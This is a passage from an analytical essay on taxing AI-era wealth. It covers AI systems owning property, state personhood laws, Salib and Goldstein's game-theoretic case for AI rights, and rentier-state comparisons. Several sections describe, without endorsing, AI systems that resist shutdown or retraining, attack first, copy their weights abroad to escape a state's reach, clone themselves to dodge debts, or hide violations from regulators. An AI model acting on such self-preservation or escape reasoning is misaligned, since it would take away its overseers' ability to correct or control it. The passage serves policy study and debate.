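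A tax on consumers is also harder to escape by moving. If a company moves its data center from Ireland to Iceland, its users in Ireland still owe the tax. The European Union already collects value-added tax this way from foreign suppliers of digital services. The main limit is that the tax would exempt businesses, which may be the heaviest users of AI.

Governments could also buy shares in AI companies through a public investment fund, which Korinek and Lockwood suggest as a way to spread the gains without discouraging investment. The fund would keep its stake wherever a company put its data centers. But a government that pays the full market price for its shares gets no more than any other investor, so the fund helps only if AI turns out to be more profitable than the market expected, or if the government can raise the money cheaply. A single unexpected tax on existing wealth would raise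 more and, in theory, distort less, but Korinek and Lockwood reject it as impractical, partly because owners would expect the government to do it again.

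## What if AI systems own wealth, or a state owns the computing power?

The theories so far assume that people own the wealth and that the ruler needs some of it. AI could undermine either assumption. AI systems might hold wealth themselves, so the threat to leave would come from software rather than people. Or a government might own the computing power and fund itself from the income, so it would hardly need taxes. Neither has happened on a large scale, and most of the arguments rest on models or on comparisons with companies and oil states.

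### Owning money and controlling it

A Roman slave could trade with a fund called the *peculium* and sometimes save enough to buy freedom. The master legally owned the fund and could take it back. Similarly, the law today treats an AI system as property, so it can't own what it earns, but it may control the money in practice.

Whoever has a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend the money in the wallet. If only a program has the key, its developer may own the money but be unable to spend it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that such a program can make payments without human intervention, but US law can't hold it responsible when something goes wrong.

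In May 2026 Justice Conder, the developer of ClawBank, announced that an AI agent named Manfred had formed its own company. According to TradeBytes' *AI agent forms its own company, gets ready to trade crypto* (2026), Manfred had an insured American bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. But the blog Rentier Digital reported that Conder had signed as the company's legal guarantor, so a person would be liable for its debts. Conder also had a product to promote, and the announcement doesn't show how much Manfred could do without him.

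Several American states have ruled out legal ownership by AI systems. The Utah Legislature (2024) forbade government bodies to recognize legal personhood in AI, including the kind companies have. Idaho and North Dakota already had such laws. Tennessee followed in April 2026 by excluding AI and "any type of machine" from the legal meaning of "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. A bill in Ohio would go further and explicitly bar AI systems from owning property or leading a business (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of these laws and bills has an expiry date or requires legislators to review it as the science changes.

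Delaware is moving the other way. A proposal set out in Fortune (2026) would let an AI agent manage the daily affairs of an "artificial intelligence company", which could hold property and go to court in its own name. The company would still have owners, so the agent would be more like a chief executive than a shareholder. Jenkins (2026) expects a bill in 2027 and questions why anyone would want to protect the owners from liability for what the agent does.

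An AI system with no owner is a harder case. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) concludes that it couldn't form a corporation under existing rules, which require legal persons to oversee the management. It might in theory form a limited liability company with no members. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* cites a 2023 paper in *Science* arguing that several states' laws don't clearly stop an AI from running a company. A court might read these statutes differently.

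### Finding somewhere to run

An AI system that controlled money could leave a country more easily than a merchant could, by sending the money over the internet and copying its weights abroad. But the copy would still need chips to run on, and those chips would be in some government's territory.

How much a copy abroad helps an AI system depends on the system's goal. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) describes a hypothetical system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. A copy in Norway would pursue that goal as well as the original in Texas, so a threat to shut down the original would have little force. A system that aimed to keep itself running might gain nothing from a copy, because the original could still be shut down.

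Small programs can already operate without depending on any one country. Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, runs on the thousands of computers that make up the Ethereum network. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, but its programs kept working. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that the ones nobody could alter weren't property that the Treasury could block. A large AI model could hardly stay out of a government's reach this way, because it needs many expensive chips working closely together and somebody to supply the electricity.

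An AI system can leave a country only if another is willing to host it. Suppose ten countries have suitable data centers and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the system has an 89 percent chance of finding at least one host. If they all follow the United States because they depend on it for chips, the chance is 20 percent. And if just one country is willing, that country can charge the system nearly everything it earns.

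*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares ownerless AI agents to ships. A court can arrest a ship and hear a claim against the ship itself, which is useful when the owner is unknown or abroad. This works because a ship has to come into port. An AI system has to run on somebody's computer, so a court could act against it in much the same way if the court could find the right computer.

### The case for giving AI systems property

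Salib and Goldstein start from a danger much worse than tax avoidance. They expect companies to build AI systems that match people at most work, can carry out long-term plans, and have goals their makers don't want. A company would shut down or retrain such a system, so the system would have reason to resist, and each side would do better by striking first.

The table gives their illustrative payoffs for either side.

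| | The other side attacks | The other side doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Leave the other side alone | 0 | 3,000 |
| Trade, if AI systems have rights | 0 | Eventually more than 5,000 |

Without trade, people and the AI system each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does, although both would prefer to be left alone. Threatening to punish the system doesn't help, because it already expects to be shut down. Promising never to shut it down doesn't help either, because people would have to give something up every time they kept the promise, so the system has reason to doubt it.

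Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them. Companies already have these rights. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power. In this example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, but after 1,667 trades the total exceeds the 5,000 that either side could gain by attacking. People then have a reason to respect the system's property, because they want the next vaccine.

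The same reasoning made a king's promise to mobile merchants believable, but the merchants could only leave, while these AI systems might also be able to attack. Salib and Goldstein cite Portugal as a warning. The Inquisition there seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practicing Judaism, and foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese at all.

The figure of 1,667 trades assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. If each side instead values the next trade at less than 99.94 percent of the current one, an endless series is worth less than 5,000, and no number of trades is enough. Salib and Goldstein's claim that dropping the assumption would generally just mean more trades is therefore not quite right. For peace to hold, both sides would have to value next year's dollar at about 80 cents or more if they trade once a day, and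 about 97 cents or more if they trade once a week. Peace therefore depends on very frequent trade or a lot of patience, which elected politicians often lack.

Trust matters too, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. If long-run trade is worth 10,000 to each side, trading is the better choice as long as the other side's chance of attacking is below 83 percent. If trade is worth only 5,100, that limit falls to 9 percent. Salib and Goldstein want to grant rights early, while AI systems are still weak, partly to show that people mean to cooperate.

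People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable even if AI systems were better at all of it. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour will pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI system short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers for the same reason. But if the scarce resource were energy, which people also need, the system would do better to take the energy for itself.

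The evidence from observed cases is about people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less violence between the two groups. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are weak evidence about software that might not fear death or value money.

### Objections to AI property

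The most serious objection is that an AI system could use its wealth to become strong enough to stop cooperating. Salib and Goldstein accept this and propose attaching duties to the rights. AI systems would have to disclose what they use computing power for. They could not buy weapons or political influence, and they could not improve themselves without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much power a violation could bring, even if it had done no harm yet. This requires regulators who can recognize a violation when a very capable system is trying to hide it.

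Another problem is that if an AI system borrows money and then makes three copies of itself, it isn't obvious which of them owes the debt. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could avoid accountability by cloning themselves. Human owners already do something similar with shell companies, but they have to hire new staff or persuade the old staff to move.

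Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems no right to copy themselves without oversight, which removes the easiest way for an AI system to leave a country. The peace they propose between humans and AI systems therefore rests on what each side would gain from trade and lose in a fight, rather than mainly on the ability to leave.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights and the computing power they run on. People would then lose much of their bargaining power, since a system that already owned its chips would have less reason to trade for them. The law professor Wulf Kaal has a more modest idea, summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026). He suggests that an agent with a good reputation record would have something to lose by misbehaving. It might also accept a temporary shutdown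 if it could keep the record and resume later, but the prospect of an indefinite shutdown would weaken or even reverse that incentive.

People might dislike the result even if everything stayed peaceful. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a "peaceful human disempowerment", in which people lose much of their share of wealth and influence without violence. For instance, AI systems could legally outbid farmers for land. The model does not capture this harm, because both sides can get richer while one side's share shrinks.

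### Would anyone else be safer?

A government that feared losing AI systems might treat them well, but whether it also treated people well would depend on whether the same rules applied to both.

Suppose AI systems leave if the tax rate goes above 20 percent, while people stay and pay up to 50 percent. Total income is 100, and the ruler wants as much revenue as possible.

| | AI systems earn 20, people earn 80 | AI systems earn 80, people earn 20 |
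|---|---|---|
| Revenue from a 20% tax on everyone | 20 | 20 |
| Revenue from a 50% tax, after AI systems leave | 40 | 10 |
| Rate the ruler chooses for everyone | 50% | 20% |
| Rate people pay if the ruler can tax them separately | 50% | 50% |

Once AI systems earn most of the income, people benefit from the AI systems' threat to leave, but only if the ruler has to tax everyone at the same rate, which is rarely the case. Governments already tax income from capital less than wages, and Trammell and Patel think the main reason is probably that capital is mobile.

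Legal protection might spread more easily. A rule against freezing accounts without a hearing would help a baker as much as an AI system, if it covered both. But an AI system has no use for a hospital or the right to hold a march, and it might settle its disputes in a separate tribunal, as rich Russians did in London. Salib and Goldstein observe that although foreign companies can't vote, governments seldom tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless. Governments that did so would lose the benefits of having the companies. That incentive protects the companies, but it doesn't obviously help the people who live near their factories.

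### When the government is the owner

In Bates and Lien's model, a ruler bargains because he needs revenue from other people's wealth. In the earlier illustration, a ruler with an income of 72.5 could gain up to 12.5, or 17 percent, by giving mobile owners a voice. If he also earned 1,000 from his own data centers, the same concession would raise his income by only about 1 percent, and he would lose relatively little if the owners left.

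This applies to a state that owns the computing power and keeps the earnings. A state that only taxes or regulates a private data center still has to persuade its owner to keep buying chips.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends the problem from rich owners to everyone who works. It argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people largely because those people make them money. Schools raise workers' earnings and therefore tax revenue, and employees can demand better treatment because their employers need them. Drago and Laine warn that if AI did the work, powerful actors would lose their incentive to invest in people.

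Suppose a school place costs the government 10 and raises the pupil's lifetime earnings by 50. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back 15, a net gain of 5. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to 20, the government gets back only 6, so a government that cared only about revenue would close the school.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine compare this future to rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens' work. Their examples include Saudi Arabia, Venezuela, Oman and Norway. They also mention the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has over $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but that is a poor example because minerals still in the ground bring the government no revenue.

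Governments also build schools because voters want them, so a lot depends on whether democracy would survive. Trammell and Patel consider the argument that workers won the vote because industry needed them, and could lose it once industry no longer does. A robot army would also make revolts easier to suppress, because a ruler would not need soldiers willing to obey him, as even an oil-rich king does now. This would remove the threat of revolt that drives Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, which ordinary people may keep after their labor has lost its value. If democracy lasts, they expect redistribution to become easier, since governments will no longer need to reward hard work.

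They also point out that it might be more efficient for the state to own all the capital and share out the income equally. They would keep private property mainly because it spreads power among more people.

### How far the comparison with oil goes

Unlike an oil field, a data center soon needs new chips, and few states can make advanced ones. Most states that relied on income from computing power would therefore have to keep a foreign supplier willing to sell. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, for example, owns an AI company called Humain. In November 2025 the US government allowed Humain and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips if they met security and reporting requirements. A supplier can restrain a ruler through such conditions, but it does so for its own purposes. These conditions were meant to protect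 American technology, and ordinary Saudis may get nothing from them.

Rivalry between states could also keep the profits small. Suppose a government sells computing power for 100 a year and spends 80 on electricity and new chips. If competitors push the price down by 15 percent, its profit falls from 20 to 5, and it has to go back to taxing its citizens. Saudi Arabia can survive a much larger fall in the oil price because its oil is so cheap to produce. But a government afraid of falling behind might put every spare dollar into chips and spend even less on schools. I don't think the experience of oil states shows which effect would be stronger, because oil doesn't become obsolete the way chips do when a rival builds better ones.

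The Carnegie Endowment (2017) argued that oil's high initial costs encourage state ownership, which provides a basis for a rentier state. Data centers also have high initial costs, but private companies have built most of the largest ones, so high costs alone don't lead to state ownership.

Some oil-rich countries have accountable governments. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969. It still taxes its citizens heavily and saves much of the oil money in a public fund. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, add that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource revenues helped them industrialize, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Researchers disagree about whether oil made other countries less democratic, so Drago and Laine's comparison doesn't show that a state rich in computing power must neglect its people.

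These cases are only partly reassuring, because Norway's companies still needed Norwegian workers and its government still needed their taxes. Nobody has observed a democracy in which most people's work had lost its value.

Alaska comes closest to showing how a promise of shared income might hold up. The state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. The payments have continued, but legislators now set the amount each year.
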